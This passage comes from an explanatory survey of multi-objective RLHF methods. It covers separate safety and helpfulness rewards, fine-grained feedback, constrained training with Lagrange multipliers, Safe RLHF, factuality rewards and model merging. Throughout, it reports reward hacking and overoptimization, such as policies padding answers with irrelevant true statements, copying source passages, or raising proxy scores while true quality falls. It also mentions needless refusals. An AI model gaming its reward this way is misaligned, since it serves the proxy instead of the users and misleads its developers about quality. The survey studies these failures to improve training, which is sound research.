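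Other developers also kept the two scores separate but combined them differently. Safe RLHF, also from 2023, maximizes helpfulness while keeping a separate harm score within a limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek scored each reply with either the helpfulness or the safety model, depending on which dataset the prompt came from. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

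For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied the scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) defines the reward as helpfulness times safety, each between 0 and 1. The three replies in the table would score 0.14, 0.13 and 0.05, so the jump at the threshold disappears. An empty reply can get the highest score under a weighted sum because it is honest and brief, but under multiplication it scores zero if its helpfulness is zero. A bare refusal would also score low, so Yuan and colleagues count a clear explanation or a safe alternative as helpful.

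They compared this approach with refusal training on two otherwise similar models. The model trained with the new approach was safer on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, about equally safe on malicious ones, and more helpful when its replies were safe. The comparison also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so these results can't all be attributed to the multiplication.

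*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) provides more direct evidence for the split. Scoring responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless prompts for task completion gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using one preference model for both. Even this comparison changed the scorer as well as the number of scores, because the safety score came from a specialized moderation system.

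### Fine-grained feedback: three reward models at three text lengths

Llama 2's models each scored a whole reply. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, also tried to tell the policy where in the reply it had gone wrong. Their policy, a T5-large model, answered questions in a paragraph using passages supplied with the question. Annotators marked the faulty parts of its answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each kind of fault:

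| Reward model | Fault | Text it scores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Each sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 |
| Factuality | False or unverifiable statements | Each sentence | +1 or −1 |
| Completeness | Missing information | The whole answer | Any number |

The policy receives each score at the last token of the text it applies to. The reward at token t is

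r(t) = Σ w × R − β × log(P(t) / P₀(t))

where the sum covers every piece of text that ends at t, R is its score and w is the weight of the model that gave it. The second term is the usual KL penalty, with P the token's current probability and P₀ its probability under the starting model. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

One of the paper's illustrations uses the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sample answer first claims, wrongly, that boiling takes longer there, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second receives +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole answer receives another +0.3 for completeness. A single preference score of −0.35 for the same answer would not identify the wrong sentence for the policy. However,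 the separate rewards add up to +0.9 even though the answer gets the question wrong.

Narrower judgements were easier for reward models to learn. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a model of overall preference. Annotators also agreed more on specific faults than on overall preference. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question.

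In a human evaluation on 200 questions, the policy trained on the three rewards made fewer relevance and factual errors than one trained on overall preference. Annotators found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. For overall quality, they preferred its answers on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other policy's on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

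These results don't isolate the benefit of separate values, because the three-reward policy also got feedback on shorter pieces of text, which can help on its own. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to avoid toxic language. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.081 when they scored toxicity after each sentence, compared with 0.130 when they scored only the finished text.

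### Why relevance and completeness compete

Wu and colleagues then varied the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed. The table shows the share of sub-sentences and sentences that the reward models classified as fault-free, and the average completeness score.

| Relevance weight | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
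| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall. Precision is the share of an answer that belongs there, and recall is the share of the needed information that the answer contains. A short answer can have perfect precision but omit useful background. Copying more from the source passages recovers the background but adds irrelevant text. During training, the relevance score rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose, until the two reached a balance.

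The reward formula helps to explain why such a small change in weight had such a large effect. For example, a true but irrelevant sentence made up of two sub-sentences adds 0.5 for factuality and subtracts the relevance weight twice. Leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty, the sentence lowers the total reward by 0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4 and by 0.1 at a weight of 0.3, but raises it by 0.1 at a weight of 0.2, which rewards the policy for padding with true statements.

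Removing one reward model at a time had larger effects:

| Reward models used | Relevant | Factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. When the factuality model was removed instead, the policy gave direct answers that didn't draw on the passages and contained made-up claims. Leaving out the completeness model did the least damage, probably because the factuality model already rewarded every additional true sentence. The scores in both tables come from the reward models used in training, but Wu and colleagues also read samples of the answers and saw the same patterns.

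Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, when they trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write accurate long answers. Rewarding only the share of correct claims raised that share from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of correct claims lowered this win rate to 36.9%, as the model included more true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said little about him and listed facts about immigration law. When the researchers instead added a reward for answers that a language model judged better than the original model's, the win rate rose to 54.4%, with 68.1% of claims correct.

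### Components and weights set by hand

In all three 2022–2023 designs, people chose the components and how to combine them. DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules, Meta tagged the risky prompts and set the threshold at 0.15, and Wu and colleagues picked the weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Moving their relevance weight by 0.1 in either direction changed the share of relevant text by 9 to 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues, who also set their weights by hand, found that raising the weight on detail from 0.01 to 0.1 in their full three-component reward cut the win rate from 51.8% to 45.7%.

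Fixed weights also apply the same trade-off to every question, although someone asking for a date needs less background than someone asking about the causes of a war. Llama 2's switch responded to the prompt, but it could only choose one score or the other. Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to examples, but the examples followed a ranking that people had written into the policy. Later systems used trained networks to set the weights for each prompt, or wrote new criteria for each prompt.

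## 2023–2025: What happens when one component is pushed too far

A fixed weight rewards a component as strongly at the end of training as at the start, even if the component no longer indicates quality. Gao and colleagues had measured this problem for a single reward model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied a reward made of several components. They replaced the fixed weights with ones that change during training, so that each component rises to a target and no further.

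### Proxy points in a dialogue task

The policy, GPT-2, generated the next line of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. Two scores compared this line with the actual next line in the transcript. METEOR measured the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score was 1 if a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise. An average intent score of 0.48 means 48% of the replies matched in category.

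Human ratings would have cost too much, so Moskovitz and colleagues built an evaluation score from six other automatic measures, which they did not intend to represent human preferences. Three of the measures (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) also measure word overlap with the real reply, and the other three measure the variety and length of the output. They chose measures that would fall if training pushed either reward too far. The score therefore peaks by design, and the experiment can only test whether a training method finds the peak and stays there.

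A proxy point is the value of a component beyond which raising it lowers true quality, represented here by the evaluation score. To find these points, they trained the policy on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked the evaluation score, which rose and then fell for both rewards.

They then pooled the measurements from these runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score for each combination of METEOR and intent. The surface peaked at a different combination from the two points found separately because the two scores are correlated, and a run that rewards only one therefore also changes the other.

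An invented example shows how this misleads. Suppose quality is 100 − (A − 6)² − (B − 4)², so the best policy scores 6 on A and 4 on B. Most changes that raise A also raise B, so when a developer rewards only A, both scores rise together from 0. Quality along this path is highest when both are 5. Rewarding only B produces the same path and the same peak. From these two runs, the developer would set both targets at 5, where quality is 98, and miss the combination of 6 and 4, where it is 100. If B had stayed constant while A rose, the developer would have found the correct target of 6 for A. By the same reasoning, a developer who adds or retrains one component may have to find the targets for all the others again.

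### Multipliers in place of fixed weights

Moskovitz and colleagues treated training as a constrained Markov decision process, a reinforcement-learning problem in which the policy maximizes one reward while the averages of other rewards meet set limits. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as it can to the starting model while each component's average score v equals its proxy point θ:

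maximize −KL(policy ‖ starting model), subject to v₁ = θ₁ and v₂ = θ₂

The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraints into one expression, the Lagrangian, with a multiplier μ for each constraint:

L = −KL(policy ‖ starting model) + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. The policy can't change the targets, so from its side L is an ordinary weighted sum in which the multipliers are the weights. The slope of L with respect to μ₁ is v₁ − θ₁, and moving against that slope with step size η gives the update

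new μ = old μ + η(θ − v)

A component's weight grows while its score is below the target and shrinks while the score is above it. Moskovitz and colleagues also kept the two component weights, μ₁ and μ₂, between −1 and 1 and gave closeness to the starting model a weight of 2 − μ₁ − μ₂, which increases as the scores rise above their targets.

The table shows three updates using their targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The scores, starting weights and step size of 10 are invented, and the table omits the smooth function that keeps the multipliers within bounds.

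| Update | METEOR score | New METEOR weight | Intent score | New intent weight | Weight on closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

METEOR is exactly on target at the third update and keeps its weight of 0.6, since the score might fall without it. The intent score has overshot its target twice, so its weight has turned negative and a reply with matching intent now loses 0.2 points. If the constraint only required the intent score to reach 0.48, the weight would stop at 0 and nothing would push the score back down.

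### Results and the cost of finding the points

The experiments compared five methods that all use PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

| Method | Aim | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the scores | Limited divergence from the starting model |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distance from the targets | None |
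| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Each score at or above its target |
| All-PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the scores | Each score at or below its target; limited divergence |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Each score equal to its target |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO the intent score kept rising past its target, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse, probably because it rewards the same scores that its constraints hold down, and its weights swung widely during training.

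Moskovitz and colleagues made the comparison fair to fixed weights by spending ten runs tuning them, as many as they used to find the proxy points. But weights tuned for one length of training may not suit another. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better than PPO, although one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the usual length.

The targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise sooner but level off lower, and setting them 10% too high pushed the policy past the peak. Targets found one component at a time also gave worse results than targets found jointly.

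Even for a small model, finding the points took ten preliminary runs of eight to ten hours each on one graphics processor, or 80 to 100 hours in total. The runs also required repeated checks against a trusted measure of quality, and a developer who could use such a measure without limit would not need a reward model.

To reduce computation, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for the targets during a single run of about 20 hours. They used Nelder-Mead, which keeps three candidate pairs of targets and repeatedly tries to replace the worst pair with a better one. The search gave strong results, but the researchers caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so one of the initial guesses could already have been good. The search also beat fixed weights when they added BLEU as a third reward, though BLEU was already one of the six measures in the evaluation score.

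The sample outputs show how far that score is from a human judgement. In one conversation, a doctor tells a patient with a sore throat that an examination is necessary. The model trained with μ-PPO continued with "What's wrong with your food?" The paper gives this output an evaluation score of 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the output from ordinary PPO. The experiment is good evidence that multipliers can hold component scores near chosen targets, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

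### Safe RLHF: the same mathematics as a cap on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a Lagrangian to limit harmful replies. Annotators marked each reply as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harmlessness data. C gives more harmful replies higher scores.

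A cap on cost requires a score with a fixed zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes the cost above zero for unsafe replies and below zero for safe ones.

Ideally every reply would have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

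The policy effectively trains on R − λC. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. A limit on the average still allows some harmful replies. For example, three replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.25. Raising d makes the limit stricter, and at d = 0.5 these four replies would break it.

A proxy point marks where a scorer stops being reliable, and developers have to find it by experiment. The limit in Safe RLHF is instead the amount of harm developers will accept, and the annotators' safety labels define zero on the harm scale. This limit keeps training from reducing harm indefinitely at the expense of helpfulness, but the helpfulness score has no ceiling, so the policy can still overoptimize it.

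Dai, Pan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Some of this improvement came from new data, since each round added annotations and the later rounds also added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

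Two comparisons from the first round better isolate the method's effect. In one, annotators gave a single overall preference for the same replies. They agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Training on the overall preference made the model clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

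The other comparison replaced λ with a fixed weight, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as judge, weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still fell short of Safe RLHF. A finer search might have narrowed the gap, since λ also has to settle at some value. But Moskovitz and colleagues point out that fixing the weights at the best multipliers from the start does not guarantee that training reaches the same solution.

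*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit. Later work has added some theory. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that need no fitted reward model and proves that they converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that every policy run during training meet the harm limits, including the altered copies used only to collect feedback.

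### Constrained training re-tested in 2025

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method, using learned reward models in place of METEOR and intent. A gold model with 8 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. They found the proxy point by running PPO several times and taking the most cautious result.

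The multiplier held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Training was unstable, and the length of the replies varied unpredictably. Replies can change greatly while their average score stays the same, and some may be much worse than those that earned that score when the developers located the proxy point.

Their explanation is based on the kind of reply rather than the size of the score. They compared replies whose tokens were all plausible given the reward model's training data with replies that had at least one implausible token. In three ordinary PPO runs, the proxy model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons for the plausible replies, but only 58% to 62% for the others. The implausible replies became more common as training went on. Their method penalizes implausible tokens directly and achieved the highest gold scores with all three sizes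 of proxy model.

The test used only one reward model, so it provides little evidence about using multipliers to balance several components. The researchers also changed how the multipliers stay within bounds, because the original function made the multipliers respond too slowly in the shorter training runs. The result mainly weakens the idea that a target score is enough to prevent overoptimization.

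### Precision, detail and relevance

The factuality experiments by Chen and colleagues show the same problem with components that matter to users. If an answer makes T claims that can be checked and F of them are correct, its reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. Here λ and μ are fixed weights, not multipliers. GPT-4o compared the answers with the original model's, and the table gives averages over six sets of questions.

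| Reward | λ | μ | Correct claims per answer | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 23.5 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 38.3 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 29.0 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 44.2 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

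Chen and colleagues had warned that a policy can game a reward for precision alone by giving short answers, but their own policy made more correct claims than before. The 1 in the reward's denominator may be the reason. They added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also favors longer answers when every claim is correct: an answer with one claim earns 0.50, while an answer with 50 earns 0.98.

The formula also rewards padding. Suppose an answer has 30 correct claims out of 40, and the policy adds 20 true but irrelevant statements. The precision term rises from 0.73 to 0.82, a gain of 0.088. If the padding makes the judge reject an answer it would have preferred, the relevance term falls by 0.1, which is more than the precision gain. With λ at 0.01, the detail term adds only 0.005, so the total reward still falls. With λ at 0.1, it adds 0.050, and the combined gain of 0.138 outweighs the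 loss. The win rates in the table follow the same pattern.

How much detail is too much also depends on the other components, as it did for METEOR and intent. With the detail weight held at 0.01, adding the relevance term raised the win rate by about 15 points.

The same problem appeared without reinforcement learning when Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had lengths within about 10% of each other. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate was only 37.8%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference score and a length penalty to its factuality rewards to guard against similar side effects.

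Chen and colleagues had no human ratings, and the relevance term rewards winning the same kind of comparison they used for evaluation. However, they used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge for training and GPT-4o for evaluation. A simple preference for longer answers can't explain the results, because among the trained models, the answers with the most correct claims won less often than those with the fewest.

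## 2023–2026: Mixing the weights of models trained on different values

Fixed weights and adaptive multipliers both produce a policy with one trade-off. If some users want more factual answers and others want more complete ones, the developer has to train a policy for each group. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postponed the choice until after training. They trained a separate policy on each reward and then averaged the policies' parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. (Researchers also call these numbers weights, hence the name weight interpolation.)

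### One expert for each reward

The method has three steps:

1. Make a copy of the same pretrained model for each reward, and train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward alone. This gives a set of experts with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on.
2. Choose coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and so on, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The mixed model has the parameters λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … Try several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the set that does best by the user's own standard.
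3. Run the mixed model like any other. It is the same size as a single expert, so it costs no more to use.

Each parameter in the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the expert models. If a parameter is 0.10 in the factuality expert and 0.30 in the completeness expert, coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 give a merged value of 0.15.

The usual alternative averages the rewards and not the parameters. A developer trains a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, then repeats the whole run for every weighting that a user might want. The number of runs soon becomes impractical:

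| Rewards | Runs for a soup | Runs for every weighting in steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 |

A coarser grid would need fewer runs, but Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in preferences can change the best policy considerably. *Personalized Soups* (2023) also mixes model weights to serve individual users with conflicting preferences, and likewise stresses that the amount of training grows linearly with the number of preferences.

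### Why averaging parameters can work

Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters usually ruins both. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so a feature that one network stores in its fifth unit may sit in the ninetieth unit of the other, and the average blends unrelated features. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that a shared pretrained model avoids this problem. Fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, and each unit keeps its role. They also give a bound on the damage. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L, the loss of an equal mixture can exceed the average loss of the two models by at most

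(L / 8) × (distance between the two models)²

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the possible damage.

Two models are linearly mode connected if performance holds up along the whole straight line between them. By the usual definition, a mixture may do no worse than the worse of the two models, give or take a small tolerance. Rame and colleagues needed something stronger, which they state as a working hypothesis:

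**Hypothesis 1 (linear mode connectivity).** For every reward Rₖ and every choice of coefficients, Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

Suppose the factuality expert scores 10 on factuality and the completeness expert scores 4. An equal mixture that scored 5 would satisfy the usual definition, but Hypothesis 1 requires at least 7, the average of the two scores. The mixture must also reach the experts' average on completeness.

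Even then, some other policy might beat the mixture on both rewards, so Rame and colleagues add a second hypothesis:

Hypothesis 2 (Pareto optimality) is that the set of all mixtures, {Σ λᵢθᵢ : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σ λᵢ = 1}, is a Pareto coverage set of the rewards.

For each point on the Pareto front, a Pareto coverage set contains at least one policy with the same scores. The true front is unknown, so in practice researchers compare a candidate set with policies that the same training procedure can reach.

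Their Lemma 1 shows that if Hypothesis 2 holds and a user's reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, R̂ = Σ μ̂ᵢRᵢ, with nonnegative weights μ̂ᵢ that sum to 1, then some mixture is optimal for that user. This follows because a policy that maximizes the weighted sum lies on the Pareto front, and under Hypothesis 2 the mixtures match every point on the front.

The lemma does not cover a user who also cares about courtesy if none of the training rewards measures it. It also does not cover a user who rejects every reply below some safety threshold, because average scores do not show how many replies fall below it.

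### When every mixture misses the best compromise

The first hypothesis can hold while the second fails. As an illustration, take a model with just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

R₁ = −(x² + 4y²), which is highest at (0, 0)

R₂ = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²), which is highest at (1, 1)

| Parameters (x, y) | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the first expert | 0 | −5 |
| (1, 1), the second expert | −5 | 0 |
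| (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The equal mixture scores −1.25 on each reward, well above the experts' average of −2.5, and every other mixture also beats the correspondingly weighted average of the experts' scores. But the point (0.8, 0.2) scores −0.80 on both rewards, and averaging can't reach it because every mixture has x equal to y. No mixture matches its scores either, since scoring at least −0.80 requires x to be at most 0.4 on R₁ and at least 0.6 on R₂.

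R₂ is more sensitive to x and R₁ to y, so the best compromise takes x mostly from the second expert and y mostly from the first. A soup can't do this because it applies the same coefficient to every parameter.

Rame and colleagues derived a limit on this loss for rewards of this quadratic kind. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any parameter, and let Δ be the amount by which each expert beats the other on its own reward. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, their formula simplifies to

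loss ≤ (Δ / 4) × ((M − 1) / (M + 1))²

Here M is 4 and Δ is 5, so the limit on the loss is 0.45, which equals the gap between −0.80 and −1.25. If both rewards had the same curvatures, M would be 1 and the best mixture would lose nothing. At M = 10, the loss could reach about 17% of Δ.

### The LLaMA-7B experiments

Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta that they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The tasks were summarizing news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a general assistant. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality.

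The mixtures of two experts scored above the straight line between the experts' own scores, as Hypothesis 1 requires. On the two summarization tasks, the researchers also trained policies on a range of reward weightings and compared their front with that of the mixtures by hypervolume. They measured hypervolume as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Task | Rewarded soup | One policy per weighting |
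|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soup, which mixed the weights from two training runs, nearly matched a whole series of runs. It left 8% more area uncovered than the series did on news and 1% less on Reddit.

These tests were run under favourable conditions, though. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and the scores came from the same reward models that had trained the experts. Outside summarization, most of the reward models scored the same quality, whether an answer was adequate, and differed only in how their developers had built them. This was also true in the test where an equal mixture of four assistant experts did well. So only the summarization tasks provide much evidence about mixing different values.

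Image experiments in the same paper suggest that the method works best when the rewards agree. For captions, the soup clearly beat direct training when the two rewards were BLEU4 and ROUGE, which both measure word overlap. It did worse than direct training when one of the rewards was METEOR, and training on METEOR alone had lowered the other scores. For generated images, results got worse when the researchers added a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. They acknowledge that the method would probably work badly with fully opposed rewards. If the same pattern holds for Schwartz's values, experts for benevolence and universalism should mix more easily than experts for universalism and power.

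### Other ways to offer many trade-offs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, kept one policy per weighting but made each policy cheaper to train. Their multi-objective DPO needs pairs of better and worse replies for one value, such as helpfulness, and a reward model for the other, such as safety. If helpfulness has weight w, the loss for each pair is

−log σ((βd − (1 − w)m) / w)

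Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model, d is how much training has raised the log-probability of the more helpful reply relative to the other one, and m is the more helpful reply's safety score minus the other's. With w = 1, the formula is ordinary DPO.

The extra term makes the policy take both values into account. If the more helpful reply leads by h points on helpfulness, the loss trains the policy toward βd = wh + (1 − w)m, the weighted sum of that reply's leads on helpfulness and safety. At the start of training, d is 0. With w = 0.5, if the more helpful reply is also two points safer, the expression inside σ is −2 and training strongly raises that reply's probability. If it is two points less safe, the expression is +2 and training raises its probability about a seventh as strongly.

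Multi-objective DPO took 4.0 GPU hours to train one policy on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. The six weightings that Zhou and colleagues used would take about 24 hours, slightly less than the two experts of a reinforcement-learning soup. Training the two experts with DPO would take even less time, but when reward models replaced human labellers, multi-objective DPO gave better trade-offs than a soup of DPO experts. The comparison would change with ten values, because multi-objective DPO needs a new policy for every weighting.

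A single policy can also learn the whole range of trade-offs if it receives the weight on each value as an input. Lee and colleagues wrote these weights into the prompt, while other researchers used them to alter the network's parameters directly. One training run then replaces the set of experts. But adding a value requires training the shared policy further, whereas a soup needs only one more expert.

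All these methods train the language model itself. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, left it unchanged and guided it while it wrote. Their guide is a second, often smaller, language model that takes the user's weights as input and rates each possible next token:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × P_guide(token, given the weights)^(1/β)

Suppose that the base model would begin a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. With most of the weight on safety, the guide might give these words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. At β = 1 the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the chance of "Sorry" rises to 73%. If a different weighting reversed the guide's probabilities, it would fall to 14%. (The numbers are invented.)

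On a test of helpfulness against harmlessness with a 7-billion-parameter model, UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129.16, compared with 68.54 for rewarded soups. Xie and colleagues measured this area from a poor reference point, so higher is better. Combining the experts' predictions instead of their parameters gave 88.73. That fits an earlier finding by Rame and colleagues, who got better captions by averaging predictions but had to run two networks.

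Xie and colleagues used the same pair of reward models to label the training data and score the results, so their test can't show whether people would prefer UniARM's replies. Guidance also adds computation each time the model is used, because the guide must process every token alongside the base model. However, a guide with 7 billion parameters could steer a model with 65 billion, which would have taken a great deal of compute to train.

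### Merging compared with mixing the data

A developer with separate datasets for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness could combine them and train one model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared this with a dozen ways of merging models. They used DPO to train expert models on five kinds of preference data, some of which covered two values at once. The table gives the gain over the original model, averaged across the three values.

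| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 9.68% | 0.39% |
| Best data mixture | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| RESM, their own merging method | 14.97% | 3.36% |

The plain soup performed worse than the best data mixture on both models. It also performed worse than one of the experts merged into it, which on Llama 3 was the expert trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. RESM did better by breaking each expert's changes into separate directions, reducing the overlap between experts, and giving each expert its own weight in every layer. Separate weights for each layer loosen the restriction that caused the problem in the two-parameter example, where one coefficient applied to both parameters.

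RESM's lead is less impressive as a safety result, because the merged Llama 3 model became much more willing to answer harmless requests but no safer. Most of RESM's gain on Llama 3 came from harmlessness, which Yang and colleagues measured with two benchmarks. The score rose from 27.0 to 69.3 on OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, but fell from 91.2 to 89.9 on SaladBench, which tests for unsafe replies.

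### Merging compared with training at the chosen weight

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) asked how closely a merged model matches one trained directly for the same trade-off. Using multi-objective DPO, they trained six models with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the rest going to harmlessness. To reach a helpfulness weight of 0.3, they averaged the models trained at 0.2 and 0.4. This is easier than making a rewarded soup, because most of the models had already been trained on both values and the ones being averaged had been trained for similar trade-offs.

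They compared each merged model with one trained at the target weight. Higher is better for helpfulness and lower is better for harm.

| Helpfulness weight | Helpfulness, direct | Helpfulness, merged | Harm, direct | Harm, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
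| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

The gap between merged and direct models averaged 1.14 over both scores and every target except 0.5. Using the nearest of the six trained models instead gave a gap of 1.69, and choosing from only three gave 2.40. However, merging was not the closest method at every weight. At 0.9, it missed the direct model's helpfulness score of 4.75 by two points. Merged models always scored between their two neighbours, and the neighbours at 0.8 and 1 scored 5.80 and 8.48 on helpfulness, so averaging them was unlikely to give a score as low as 4.75.

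But this may reflect a poor direct model at 0.9, since the one trained at 0.8 was both more helpful and less harmful (11.76). At 0.3 the merged model beat the direct one on both scores. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. They advise training directly when the exact behaviour matters, though their table suggests that a single direct run may not deliver the intended trade-off either.

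Some pairs of values don't need an adjustable trade-off. In data scored by people, the helpfulness and correctness scores ranked different replies higher in only 3% of pairs of replies, and multi-objective DPO improved both values at every weight. For helpfulness and brevity the figure was 77%, and there was a clear trade-off. This rate didn't predict the results on data scored by GPT-4, where the scores rarely conflicted but no model improved on both values. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive. Blocking repetition during generation raised both scores, so part of the apparent conflict between values came from how the models generated text.

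### Experts that drift apart

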